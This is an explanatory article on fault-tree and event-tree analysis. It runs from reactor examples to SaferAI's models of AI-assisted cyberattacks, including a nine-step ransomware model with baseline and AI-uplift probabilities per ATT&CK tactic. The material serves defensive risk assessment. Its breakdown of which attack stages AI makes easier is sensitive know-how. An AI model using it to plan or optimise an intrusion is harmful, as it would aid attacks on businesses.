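# Fault trees for estimating the probability of AI-enabled attacks, and when to stop splitting steps

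## What is a fault tree, and what does it calculate?

A fault tree is a diagram that traces one unwanted event back to the combinations of smaller events that could cause it. Engineers use fault trees for reactors, aircraft and spacecraft, assigning a probability to each of the smallest events and calculating from these the probability of the accident at the top. Security analysts adopted fault trees to study attacks, and some now apply them to attacks in which people get help from an AI system, such as a computer intrusion or an attempt to make a biological weapon. Few records exist from which to calculate a success rate for these attacks, but an analyst can still ask what steps an attacker would have to complete and how likely each one is to succeed. The reliability of the result depends on which steps the analyst includes, how those steps affect one another, and where the analyst stops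 splitting them. The logic and arithmetic are the same for a pump failure as for an attack, and the pump is a simpler first example.

### Events and gates

The root of the tree is the *top event*, the outcome whose probability the analyst wants. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) advise choosing it carefully in *Fault Tree Handbook*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's textbook on the method. The analysis becomes unmanageable if the top event is too general, and gives too narrow a view of the system if it is too specific. Their examples range from an airliner crash that kills several hundred people to a car that does not start when the driver turns the key.

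The steps, or nodes, that lead to the top event sit below it in the tree. A *basic event* is a step that the analyst assigns a probability directly instead of splitting it further. Engineers usually stop at component failures for which they can get data. *Gates* show how steps combine. The event above an *AND gate* occurs only if all the steps below it occur. For example, a plant loses its on-site direct current only if both diesel generators and the battery fail. The event above an *OR gate* occurs if at least one of the steps below it occurs. For example, a valve may be shut because its hardware failed, because somebody made a mistake, or because a test is under way. Some models of attacks add a CHOICE gate, for an attacker who can try only one of several options.

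The inputs to an AND gate jointly cause its output, while each input to an OR gate is a more specific version of the output. For example, "valve shut by human error" is one case of "valve shut". Vesely and colleagues use this difference to check for badly drawn trees. If an input to an OR gate is a cause of the output and not an instance of it, the analyst has probably left out an AND gate.

The test is also useful outside engineering. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a paper largely from the organisation SaferAI, sketches a fault tree whose top event is an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. The tree combines four branches: AI generates convincing fakes AND human oversight misses them OR targeted delivery reaches persuadable voters OR recommendation algorithms amplify the content. It is an illustration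 in a table, with no numbers attached. Read literally, though, it implies that amplification alone would destabilise the election, even if there were no fakes to amplify. A probability calculated from this tree would be far too high, even with good estimates for every branch, because the gates are wrong.

A fault tree also includes only the causes that the analyst judged credible for its top event, so the calculated probability does not account for any others.

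### Minimal cut sets

A small example from the handbook serves for the rest of the definitions. A reactor draws water from an inexhaustible source through two parallel pumps and one valve. Ignoring the pipes, the tree looks like this:

- No water reaches the reactor (top event, OR gate)
  - The valve fails closed (basic event C)
  - Both pumps fail (AND gate)
    - Pump 1 fails to run (basic event A)
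    - Pump 2 fails to run (basic event B)

A *minimal cut set* is a set of basic events that are together enough to cause the top event, but not enough if any one of them doesn't occur. This tree has two minimal cut sets, one containing only the valve failure and the other containing both pump failures. The valve and pump 1 failing together would also stop the water, but that set isn't minimal because the valve failure is enough by itself.

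Nobody needs algebra to see this in a system with three parts. In larger trees the same basic event tends to turn up in several branches, and then the cut sets are hard to spot by eye. Vesely and colleagues show the method on a messier tree with the same three basic events. Its top event requires two things at once: that A, B or C occurs, and that either C occurs or A and B both do. Writing "+" for "or" and "·" for "and", that is

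(A + B + C) · (C + A·B)

Multiplying out, then removing repeated events within each term and repeated terms, gives C, A·B, A·C, B·C and A·B·C. Every other combination that contains C is redundant, because C alone is sufficient. This leaves C + A·B, which is the tree drawn above, so the two diagrams are logically equivalent even though they look different.

Cut sets are informative before anyone has estimated any probabilities. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, NASA's successor to the 1981 text, point out that a cut set with only one member marks a weak link. A cut set made up of identical parts is also suspect, because one manufacturing defect could disable all of them, including the spares.

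### From basic events to the top event

Two events are independent if the occurrence of one makes no difference to the probability of the other. For independent events with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the gates have simple formulas:

AND: P(all occur) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: P(at least one occurs) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The output of an OR gate does not occur only if none of its inputs occur, so the second formula multiplies the inputs' probabilities of not occurring and subtracts the product from 1.

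When events are not independent, the product for an AND gate needs conditional probabilities. This is the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The bar means "given that", so each factor is the probability of the next event given that all the earlier ones have happened. The rule holds for any events. It reduces to the simple product when the earlier events don't change the probabilities of the later ones.

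Now some numbers for the water supply, all of them invented. Let the valve fail with probability 0.01 and each pump with probability 0.05, independently. The two cut sets then have these probabilities:

- valve: 0.01
- both pumps: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

The top event has probability 1 − (0.99 × 0.9975) ≈ 0.0125, or about one in eighty. Suppose instead that pump 2 must carry the whole load once pump 1 has stopped, which raises its failure probability to 0.2 (also invented). By the chain rule, the probability that both pumps fail is then 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, and the top event's probability rises to about 0.02.

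The messier tree shows why analysts extract cut sets. Applying the formulas to it gate by gate, with the original invented numbers, gives 0.1065 for the first requirement and 0.0125 for the second. Multiplying these gives 0.0013, which is less than a ninth of the correct value. The error arises because multiplying treats the two requirements as independent, but both depend on the same three basic events.

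Engineers often use the rare event approximation, which adds the probabilities of the cut sets instead of applying the OR formula. Here it gives 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.0125, which is within 0.25% of the exact figure. For two events the exact rule is P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). The approximation drops the last term, so it can overstate the answer but never understate it. Vesely and colleagues put the error within about 10% when the probability of the top event is below 0.1. Elsewhere in the handbook they apply the same limit to the individual events, which is too loose. For example, ten independent events at 0.09 each add up to 0.90, while the true probability that at least one occurs is 0.61.

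The same arithmetic also ranks the causes. In the invented example, the valve accounts for four fifths of the top event's probability. Halving the valve's failure probability reduces the total to 0.0075, while halving each pump's reduces it only to 0.0106. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider these rankings as valuable as the top event's probability, and report that often only 10 to 20 per cent of the basic events contribute significantly to it. For someone deciding where to put a safeguard, the ranking may well be more useful than that probability.

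### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from an outcome and works backwards to its causes, while an *event tree* starts from a trigger and works forwards to its possible outcomes, branching each time a safeguard succeeds or fails. Large safety studies use both. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe an accident sequence as an initiating event followed by the failure or success of successive systems, where each probability is conditional on everything earlier in the sequence. When a system is too complex to have its own failure record, analysts build a fault tree to estimate its probability of failure.

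Again with invented figures, a pipe breaks once in a thousand years on average, the water supply then fails with probability 0.0125, and the containment building then leaks with probability 0.1. The worst branch, in which all three happen, has a frequency of 0.001 × 0.0125 × 0.1, or a little over one in a million per year. The branch in which the water supply fails but the containment holds is nine times as frequent. The 0.0125 comes from the fault tree above and applies here only if a broken pipe does not itself make the pumps or the valve more likely to fail.

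Touzet and colleagues also apply event trees to AI. Their example begins when a developer releases, without sufficient safeguards, a model that can devise convincing phishing schemes. The tree then branches on whether attackers adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether critical infrastructure is compromised, with end states from minor disruption to widespread power failure. Working forwards suits the question of what might follow from a release. If the question is how likely a given attack is to succeed, it is more natural to work backwards from that success. When an attack has a single route and each step follows the last, a fault tree with one AND gate multiplies the same conditional probabilities as the successful path of an event tree.

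### From missiles to attackers

H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories devised fault tree analysis in 1962, under a US Air Force contract to examine the Minuteman missile's launch control system. Vesely and colleagues report that an overview of the whole missile needed only three trees, for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental motor ignition and a faulty launch.

Fault tree analysis had less early success at NASA. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, a calculation early in the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low probability of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home. The result discouraged NASA from using quantified risk analysis, and the agency relied on qualitative methods until after the *Challenger* accident of 1986.

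The Reactor Safety Study, which US nuclear regulators published in 1975 as WASH-1400, combined fault trees with event trees to estimate the risks of the country's commercial reactors. Its team had found that fault trees for a whole plant grew too large, so they used event trees to divide the problem into manageable sequences. The industry adopted the approach after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the Fault Tree Handbook was published in 1981.

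Computer security adopted the idea in the form of the threat tree. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of such diagrams, credits the first one to Weiss and describes the common procedure of making a feared event the root and refining it into causes or consequences. The version that became popular was the attack tree, which the cryptographer Bruce Schneier presented to programmers in a magazine article, *Attack Trees* (1999). He argued that "secure" means nothing without saying from whom and for how long, and called for a way to model threats against computer systems. In his trees, the attacker's goal is the root and the ways of achieving it are the leaves. He had already filed a patent application in December 1996 in which nodes could be assigned a cost, a time or a probability, or simply marked "feasible" or "infeasible".

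An attack tree uses the same gates as a fault tree, but its top event is a goal that an attacker is trying to achieve. Its basic events are steps the attacker completes, rather than breakdowns as in the reactor. An AND gate in the reactor's tree represents redundancy, such as a second pump that must also fail. In an attack tree, it represents several steps that must all succeed. A minimal cut set is a complete route to the goal with no unnecessary steps, and if it has only one member, the attack needs only that step to succeed.

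Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer give a deliberately simple example in *A Probabilistic Framework for Security Scenarios with Dependent Actions*. To infect a computer, an attacker must get a virus file onto the machine and have it executed, and the file can arrive as an e-mail attachment or on a USB stick. Their full tree also includes the defender's countermeasures, which this calculation omits. With invented, independent probabilities of 0.5 for the attachment, 0.4 for the stick and 0.6 for execution, the OR gate gives 1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.70 for delivery, and the AND gate gives 0.70 × 0.6 = 0.42 for infection. Kordy and colleagues call independence an unrealistic assumption for real situations.

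The engineer's shortcut of adding the cut sets' probabilities fails in this example. The two cut sets, attachment with execution and stick with execution, have probabilities 0.30 and 0.24, which add up to 0.54, more than a quarter too high. The OR formula gives 0.47, which is still too high because both cut sets contain the execution step and the formula treats it as two separate chances. The sum can be far too high even when the top event is improbable. If each delivery route worked with probability 0.9 and execution with only 0.05, the true answer would be just under 0.05, but the cut sets would add up to 0.09. Stamatelatos and colleagues explain that addition normally works for engineers because most failure probabilities are below 0.1. A competent attacker may well complete many steps with a probability far above that, so an analyst should calculate the tree exactly.

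The reversal also means the analyst must decide which event the top probability describes. Engineers distinguish failures per hour from failures per demand, where a demand is an occasion when someone needs the part to work. The counterpart of a demand is an attempt, and the top event of most interest here is that one attempt succeeds. Its probability doesn't account for how many people try. With an invented success probability of 0.02 per attempt, fifty independent attempts give 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. A reader who mistakes the probability per attempt for the probability of at least one success will badly underestimate the danger, and two analysts may appear to disagree only because they are estimating different probabilities.

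### Numbers without failure records

Engineers can look up how often similar pumps or valves have failed, but no such table exists for the steps of an attack with a new AI system. Touzet and colleagues note that records are a problem even for the baseline, which is the same attack without significant help from AI. Analysts therefore use *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities and ranges from people who know the subject. Where AI aggravates an existing risk, Touzet and colleagues write that experts are typically asked how likely a particular step is, given an AI system with a particular measured capability.

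The structure matters because unaided judgement goes wrong in known ways. For instance, people overestimate the probability of events that come easily to mind, such as a recent, well-publicised failure. The usual precautions are a formal protocol, training in how to state probabilities, and a panel varied enough for individual biases to partly cancel out. Because an honest expert gives a range rather than a single number, analysts often run the tree thousands of times, each time drawing a value for every basic event from its range. This produces a range for the probability of the top event. The width of that range reflects only the uncertainty the experts expressed about the steps they were asked to assess, not the possibility that a step is missing or a gate is wrong.

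## How is an AI-enabled attack broken into steps?

Unlike a reactor, an attack has no list of parts, so the analyst first has to decide on the attacker, the target and the means of attack. SaferAI published a procedure for this in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the general method, and a companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

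### Attacker, target and method

A single probability of success for all AI-assisted cyberattacks would mean little, because it would average hobbyists with intelligence agencies and corner shops with power grids. The SaferAI team therefore builds a separate model for each *scenario*, a fixed combination of attacker type, target type and method of attack. They place attackers on a five-level scale of operational capacity from the research institute RAND, from OC1 (amateur attempts by hobbyists) to OC5 (top-priority operations by the most capable states). They take target types from American and British government lists of critical infrastructure sectors, and their starting list of methods from a study of incidents in which attackers tried to use AI.

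These lists give 560 combinations, far too many to model. For the cyber report, Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that are already common and dropped near-duplicates and unrealistic pairings, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. Nine remained, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Four of the nine form two pairs, each with the same attack on a small and a large target, to explore whether AI helps attackers succeed against better-defended victims.

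Because the team screened for scenarios where AI should help, the average effect across the nine models isn't the average effect of AI on cyberattacks. The preference for common attacks also made the team less likely to include combinations that nobody has seen yet. Murray and colleagues mention one in the methodology paper, an AI agent that attacks autonomous vehicles with an AI worm. They accept the omission because their models cover only the next twelve months, and they expect novel attacks to be a small part of the risk over that period.

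A scenario also needs more detail than its three labels. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), an earlier pilot from the same organisation, asked security experts about a cybercrime group attacking an S&P 500 company. The experts wanted to know how well the company defended itself, how good the group was at using AI, and how much time the group had, because any of these could change the answer substantially. The later scenario for ransomware against a small enterprise is much more specific. A group of about ten people with around $1 million in resources attacks a company with 75 to 250 employees, revenue of $10–50 million and basic security in place.

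### The risk equation

With the scenario fixed, the expected harm in a year is a product of four terms:

annual risk = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per successful attempt

The cyber models measure harm in dollars, averaged over possible years. This average is not the probability that at least one attack succeeds.

Many risk analysts use only three terms, combining the first two into a single frequency. Murray and colleagues split the frequency because AI could raise it by drawing in people who would not otherwise have tried or by letting existing attackers work faster.

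They build a tree only for the probability of success, which they consider the most complex of the four terms. Breaking down this term also helps most when choosing a safeguard or designing a test of an AI system. As in any fault tree, the analyst works backwards from the successful attack, splitting it into necessary or sufficient events until each step is *estimable*, meaning that an expert can give it a reasoned probability with a range.

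The equation works only if "attempt" means the same thing in every term. In the ransomware model, an attempt begins when the group tries to break into a company it has already selected, so automated scanning of the internet for weak targets doesn't count. Murray and colleagues found a figure of 493 million ransomware attempts worldwide in 2022, which would mean about 160,000 a year for each person they assume to be in the business. An analyst could use a definition that broad, but would then need a very low probability of success. Combining the broad count with a success probability for serious break-in attempts would overstate the harm enormously.

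### Tactics as candidate steps

The steps in the cyber report come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour. The catalogue has 14 *tactics*, which are objectives such as gaining initial access to a network or sending data out of it. Under each tactic it lists *techniques*, the specific methods for reaching that objective. For each scenario, Murray and colleagues go through all 14 tactics and keep those whose failure would defeat the whole attack. These become the inputs to one AND gate.

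Attackers use the catalogue's tactics in different orders, skip some and return to others. For example, an intruder may have to move from one computer to another several times. Murray and colleagues ask experts for one probability that covers every use of a tactic within the attack. They acknowledge that this gives up some accuracy for simplicity, since a second move may well be easier once the first has worked. The model also treats each tactic as either succeeding or failing, so it cannot represent a partial success, such as stealing half the files.

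Murray and colleagues decided against the more literal approach of drawing an attack tree, of the kind Schneier popularised, for one typical company network. One network cannot represent how AI's effects vary across many networks, and data on particular network set-ups are sparse. A tree this detailed might also need an impossible number of expert estimates, with so many dependences between them that the model would risk overfitting (fitting quirks of its inputs).

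All three objections apply to modelling one specific network, not to trees in general. The methodology paper explicitly does not reject trees, and it embeds them in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which. The model it builds from tactics is still a fault tree, but a shallow one, so each probability is an average over dissimilar targets. A 60% chance of getting in could mean that attackers would always get into six companies in ten and never into the other four, or that every company is moderately exposed.

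### Alternatives, and a formula that needs correcting

Some tactics are worth splitting into techniques, which then need their own gate. An OR gate is used when the attacker can try every technique in the same attack. If trying one technique rules out the others, a CHOICE gate is used instead. In the methodology paper's example, a thief can send stolen data out through a covert network channel or have an insider carry it out, but can't do both because of the risk of exposure.

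The difference can be large. Suppose that two options would succeed with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2 (invented figures). If the attacker can try both independently, the OR formula gives

1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44

Under a CHOICE gate, the probability is an average of the options, weighted by how likely the attacker is to pick each one. With an even choice, that is

(0.5 × 0.3) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.25

The attacker succeeds with probability at most 0.3, by always picking the better option. Using an OR gate when the attacker gets only one try therefore overstates the probability, in this case by almost half even for an attacker who chooses best. The CHOICE gate also requires estimates of the weights, which concern the attacker's decisions more than the difficulty of the steps.

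The AND gate should be the simple one, but the formula for it in the methodology paper contains a mistake. Murray and colleagues write xⱼ = 1 if step j has occurred and xⱼ = 0 if it has not, and give the probability of the output as

p₁^x₁ × p₂^x₂ × … × pₘ^xₘ

Any number raised to the power zero is 1, so a step that has not occurred simply drops out of the product. With two required steps at 0.6 and 0.5, the formula gives 0.3 when both have occurred, 0.6 when the second is missing, and 1 when both are missing. An AND gate should return zero in the last two cases. The correct form puts the indicator in the product instead of the exponent:

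(x₁ × p₁) × (x₂ × p₂) × … × (xₘ × pₘ)

The mistake probably came from the OR formula, where the exponent is correct. That formula multiplies the chances that each cause *fails* to produce the output, so an absent cause should contribute a factor of 1. The mistake doesn't affect the ransomware baseline below, which is an ordinary product of step probabilities.

### Where AI enters the tree

Murray and colleagues first give each step a baseline value based on incident reports, industry surveys and government statistics, and an expert then reviews each model. Most of these sources date from before attackers used AI widely. As evidence that AI mattered little in that period, they note that OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the tasks in one security benchmark as late as May 2024. It did solve some tasks, though, so the baseline may include a little AI assistance.

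To test the review, the team altered three of the twelve probabilities in one model, and the reasons given for them, before sending it to a reviewer. He objected to all three. This suggests he read the model closely, but he was only one reviewer, and spotting a planted error is easier than knowing the right value.

The analysts next estimate *uplift*, the change from the baseline when attackers use an AI system of a stated capability. They use benchmarks to state that capability. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. The analysts rank the tasks by difficulty, select about five, and ask the experts how probable the step would be if each one were the hardest task the model could solve.

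In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues define the "hardest" task a model can solve as one where the model solves it, and easier ones, more than nine times in ten, and usually fails on anything harder. They encourage the experts to consider what else such a model could probably do, and not only whether the task resembles the step. For each level, the expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range.

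The answers form a curve that relates benchmark performance to the probability of the step. The main advantage of this approach is that an analyst can then use the curve to estimate the probability for a new AI system without convening the experts again, at least until systems score too high for the benchmark to tell them apart. But the estimate depends heavily on how much benchmark performance indicates about the step, and for some steps it indicates very little. For example, neither benchmark tests anything like negotiating a ransom. The cyber report uses Cybench for that step, on the grounds that its cryptography puzzles indicate how well the attackers might encrypt the victim's files.

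The estimates also assume that attackers have full access to the system's dangerous capabilities, either because they have bypassed its safeguards or because they have modified a system they can run themselves. An analyst therefore has to account separately for safeguards that could prevent this access.

### The ransomware model, step by step

Murray and colleagues publish one model in full, for a ransomware attack on a small enterprise. In this model, the attackers break in through a known weakness in the company's internet-facing systems, steal its data and encrypt its files. They then demand payment both to restore the files and to keep the stolen data private.

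Of the 14 tactics, the model omits three (persistence, defence evasion and credential access) as inessential or already covered by other steps. It sets the probability of reconnaissance and resource development, which come before the break-in, at 100%, because if either fails, no attempt takes place. That leaves nine steps. In the table, the baseline column gives the most likely value and the 5th and 95th percentiles. The other two columns give the most likely values from simulated experts, which were copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructed to answer as various kinds of security specialist.

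| Step | Baseline | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves the hardest benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% (25–90) | 66% | 77% |
| Execution of the attackers' code | 50% (20–90) | 61% | 60% |
| Privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights) | 70% (25–90) | 76% | 82% |
| Discovery (mapping the network) | 85% (70–95) | – | – |
| Lateral movement (spreading to other machines) | 65% (50–80) | 70% | 71% |
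| Collection of sensitive data | 90% (75–95) | – | – |
| Command and control (directing the intrusion from outside) | 90% (80–100) | – | – |
| Exfiltration (sending the data out) | 85% (70–90) | – | – |
| Impact (encrypting the files) | 80% (60–90) | 82% | 84% |
| **All nine steps** | **6.4%** | **about 10%** | **about 13%** |

Every baseline step succeeds at least half the time, but only about one attempt in sixteen gets through all nine:

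0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.064

The individual figures are judgements informed by statistics, and Murray and colleagues show their reasoning for each. For lateral movement, they chose 65% after noting that small companies rarely divide their networks into sealed sections, which helps the intruder, and that about a third of British businesses keep a backup physically isolated from the internet, which makes the attack harder. For execution, they found that roughly half of companies had advanced detection tools but could not tell whether those companies were small, so they chose 50% with a very wide range.

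The model has a tenth step, in which the victim pays, with a baseline of 30%. Including it would reduce the total from 6.4% to 1.9%, but Murray and colleagues apply it to the harm instead. They put the average ransom at $550,000, so a technically successful attack costs the victim an expected 0.3 × $550,000 = $165,000 in ransom, plus about $650,000 to recover. This is sensible because a company whose files are encrypted has to rebuild its systems whether or not it pays, and a tree that ended with payment would miss the recovery costs of every victim who refused.

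The complete baseline calculation, with harm rounded to $0.8 million, is

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Murray and colleagues reach the figure of 10 groups by starting from an assumed total of 700 ransomware crews and narrowing it by size, choice of target and method. Their figure of 200 attempts per group per year is weaker, and was chosen by weighing three estimates. One is that a ten-person group could manage about 150 attempts a year. The other two, 350 and 400, come from dividing the number of successes a group has or needs by a success probability of about 10%. The finished model has a success probability of 6.4%, which would raise those two estimates to roughly 550 and 625, above the model's own upper limit of 500. An error in the success probability can therefore also distort the number of attempts, so the terms of the risk equation are less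 separate than they look.

The dashes in the table mark steps with a baseline of 85% or more, which the team did not re-estimate for AI, to limit the experts' workload. The published table shows slightly different numbers for these steps, such as 91% for exfiltration, but they are practically the same at both levels of AI capability and presumably come from fitting curves to the baseline ranges. The totals in the last two columns are products of the values above them, with the baseline used wherever there is a dash, and do not come from Murray and colleagues. With the AI of October 2025, no step gains more than about 11 percentage points, but the attack as a whole becomes about 1.6 times as likely to succeed because the small gains multiply.

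These products are only a rough guide. A most likely value is the peak of an expert's range, and Murray and colleagues warn that combining peaks across steps and experts is statistically unsound. They calculated their totals by Monte Carlo simulation, running the model 100,000 times with values drawn at random from the estimated ranges. For the AI of October 2025, the most common result was 1.6%, with 90% of results between 0.4% and 15%. For AI that solves the hardest benchmark tasks, the most common result was 4.4%, with a range from 1.3% to 18%.

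Comparing that 1.6% with the baseline of 6.4% does not show that AI makes the attack less likely to succeed, because the two numbers are different statistics. When the ranges are wide, the most common product can be far below the product of typical values. For example, if two independent probabilities could each be anything between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, their product would average 0.25 but would fall close to 0 more often than close to any other number. A fair comparison has to put the baseline through the same simulation and compare the same statistic. Murray and colleagues compare averages when they calculate uplift for their scenarios.

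### Two coarser ways to divide the attack

The pilot study of March 2025 used the same risk equation with a much simpler tree. Murray and colleagues divided the attack on the S&P 500 company into six components. Three are quantities: the number of groups, the attempts each makes per year, and the damage from a successful attack. The other three are the conditional probabilities that the group gets in by targeted phishing, then develops and deploys malware, and then achieves its objectives. The last of these covers four ATT&CK tactics, from lateral movement to exfiltration. In the small-enterprise model, the probabilities for those four tactics multiply to about 45%. An expert using the simpler tree would have to estimate the combined probability directly.

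The pilot collected estimates only for the malware step. Starting from a given baseline of 25%, the experts put that step's probability of success at 30–35% with the AI models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest Cybench tasks. If AI leaves the other two steps unchanged, the overall probability of success rises by the same factor as this step's, whatever the other two probabilities are. That factor is 1.2 to 1.4 with the models of the time and 1.6 to 2.6 with the more capable model.

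But only seven experts answered every question, and the team excluded the responses of two people who had misunderstood the task. The experts worked in two groups, whose estimates diverged. On the fourth of the five tasks, the final estimates in one group were 55% to 60%, while both estimates recorded in the other were 33%. The more cautious group argued that real malware development is messy, with many interconnected problems, and that solving isolated puzzles is weak evidence of being able to do it. Splitting the steps further wouldn't have settled this disagreement, which was about the benchmark.

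Murray and colleagues also propose dividing the malware step into the probability that attackers obtain the AI capability and the probability that they succeed given that they have it. They asked only about the latter. Anyone who wants to combine the two should remember that attackers without the AI can still succeed at the baseline rate. Suppose that half of them obtain it (an invented figure), and that success is 35% with it and 25% without. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.35 gives 17.5%, which is lower than if the AI did not exist. The correct figure includes both groups:

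(0.5 × 0.35) + (0.5 × 0.25) = 0.30

Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) divide the problem differently again, in a framework for assessing the risks of AI in general. Murray and colleagues quote their formula for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

This formula is a valid application of the chain rule with three factors. It explicitly accounts for whether an AI system has the capability at all and whether anybody misuses it, both of which the SaferAI models take as given. But the third factor covers every step of the attack, so the formula cannot show which step AI makes easier or where a defender should intervene. Wisakanto and colleagues intend it for coarse bands that span orders of magnitude, which they combine with a separate severity scale.

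The formula is also better suited to rare events than to common ones. In the ransomware model, ten groups make a total of 2,000 attempts a year, and about 128 succeed. The probability that at least one succeeds is practically 1, with or without AI, so the result of a formula for whether harm occurs would barely change if an AI system doubled the number of victims. For an attack that nobody has yet carried out, such as the release of an engineered pathogen, the main question is whether it happens at all, and three factors may be the most anyone can estimate.

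## Which steps belong in the tree, and how is double counting avoided?

If the analyst lists the wrong steps, the overall probability estimate can be wrong even when the estimate for each step is accurate. It is too low if the tree treats an optional step as required or counts the same failure twice, and too high if the tree omits a step that attackers need.

### Necessary and sufficient steps

A step is *necessary* if the attack cannot succeed without it. In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues write this as

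P(s | ¬sᵢ) = 0

where s is the success of the whole attack, sᵢ is the success of step i, and ¬ means "not". In words, the test is: if this step fails and everything else goes as well as it could, does the attack still fail? Steps are *jointly sufficient* if the attack succeeds whenever all of them do.

An AND gate needs both properties. If every step is necessary, the attack can succeed only in cases where all the steps succeed, so

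P(s) ≤ P(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

The two sides are equal only if the steps are jointly sufficient as well as necessary, but Murray and colleagues derive the equality from necessity alone. A burglar has to get into the house and find the jewellery, but could do both and still be caught on the way out. The product of the two steps' probabilities is therefore an upper limit on the chance of success, and the tree needs another step for the escape.

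For an OR gate the conditions are reversed. Each input has to be sufficient by itself, and the list has to include every route.

| Gate | Condition | If it doesn't hold, the result is |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Each step is necessary | too low |
| AND | The steps are jointly sufficient | too high |
| OR | Each step is sufficient by itself | too high |
| OR | There are no other routes | too low |

The election tree described earlier breaks the third condition, because amplification alone would not destabilise an election.

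Whether a step passes the necessity test depends on the top event. In the ransomware model, an attack succeeds only if the attackers both steal data and encrypt files. But Ghost, a real group that Murray and colleagues give as an example, often threatens to sell stolen data without having taken much. Theft is therefore necessary for the attack as modelled, but not for extortion in general. Removing the two theft steps (collection and exfiltration) raises the baseline from 6.4% to 8.4%, if encryption is just as likely without them. On these figures, nearly a quarter of the attacks that encrypt a company's files count as failures, even though the company still has to rebuild its systems.

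Whether a step passes the test also depends on its wording. "Gets into the network" passes, but "sends a convincing e-mail" fails if the attackers could get in some other way. A step is more likely to be necessary if it is worded as an objective rather than a method. ATT&CK's tactics are objectives, so they suit an AND gate, while its techniques are methods and often belong under an OR or CHOICE gate.

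Incident records can show that a step is not necessary if they include even one attack that succeeded without it. They are much less useful for estimating how often the step succeeds. Murray and colleagues point out that attackers typically reveal information only about their successes, and in a record of successes every necessary step has a success rate of 100%.

### Steps that help but are not necessary

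In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues advise against adding "nice to haves", steps the scenario can succeed without. They follow the same rule in the cyber report, keeping only the tactics whose failure would stop the whole attack. Within a tactic, they add only the techniques essential to the scenario, because many in the catalogue are redundant or apply only in special circumstances.

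An invented example shows what the rule prevents. A burglar tries to disable the alarm and manages it 60% of the time. The burglary succeeds with probability 0.40 if the alarm is off and 0.15 if it is on. The true probability of success is

(0.6 × 0.40) + (0.4 × 0.15) = 0.30

An analyst who puts "disables the alarm" under an AND gate gets 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.24, which is a fifth too low because every burglary with a working alarm then counts as a failure.

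The same mistake exaggerates uplift. Suppose a new tool lets the burglar disable the alarm 90% of the time. The true probability of a successful burglary rises by a quarter, from 0.30 to 0.375, but the probability calculated with the AND gate rises by half, from 0.24 to 0.36. The tree therefore underestimates the probability of the burglary and doubles the relative increase attributed to the tool. For an analyst who mainly wants to know how much AI helps, the error in the uplift may well be more serious than the error in the probability.

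Leaving the step out of the tree is correct only if the remaining estimates account for it. The right estimate for the rest of the burglary is 0.30, averaged over the cases where the alarm is on and off. An expert who pictures a competent burglar with the alarm already off will answer 0.40, a third too high, so the question has to mention that the alarm may be on or off. The tree could instead have separate paths for the two cases, but the methodology paper also advises against steps whose outcome determines which path the attack takes. In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models leave out tactics that raise the chance of success but aren't strictly necessary.

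The necessity test need not be applied too rigidly. If h is the probability that the helpful step works and b is the probability that the attack succeeds without it, the AND gate omits

(1 − h) × b

In the burglary example, this is 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06. If b were only 0.01, the true probability would be 0.244, and the AND gate's estimate of 0.24 would be close enough. So an analyst can reasonably keep a step that attackers almost always need.

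### Charging the same failure to several steps

The methodology paper also advises against steps that fail for the same reasons as earlier ones. Detection causes the most trouble, because a defender might notice an intruder at almost any stage. Suppose that attackers have a 0.7 chance of staying unnoticed for the whole attack (an invented figure). Three experts estimate the break-in, the spread through the network and the theft of data, and each lowers the estimate to allow for that danger. The tree then contains

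0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34

which is less than half the correct figure. But 0.34 would be right if the defender had three separate chances to notice, and the attackers got past each one with probability 0.7. The analyst has to find out which of these the experts meant. It helps to ask for the reasons a step might fail, and not only for a number, and then to assign each reason to one step. The question can also specify that nobody has noticed the attackers so far. With that wording, three equal shares of the overall danger would be about 0.89 each, and their product would be 0.7 again.

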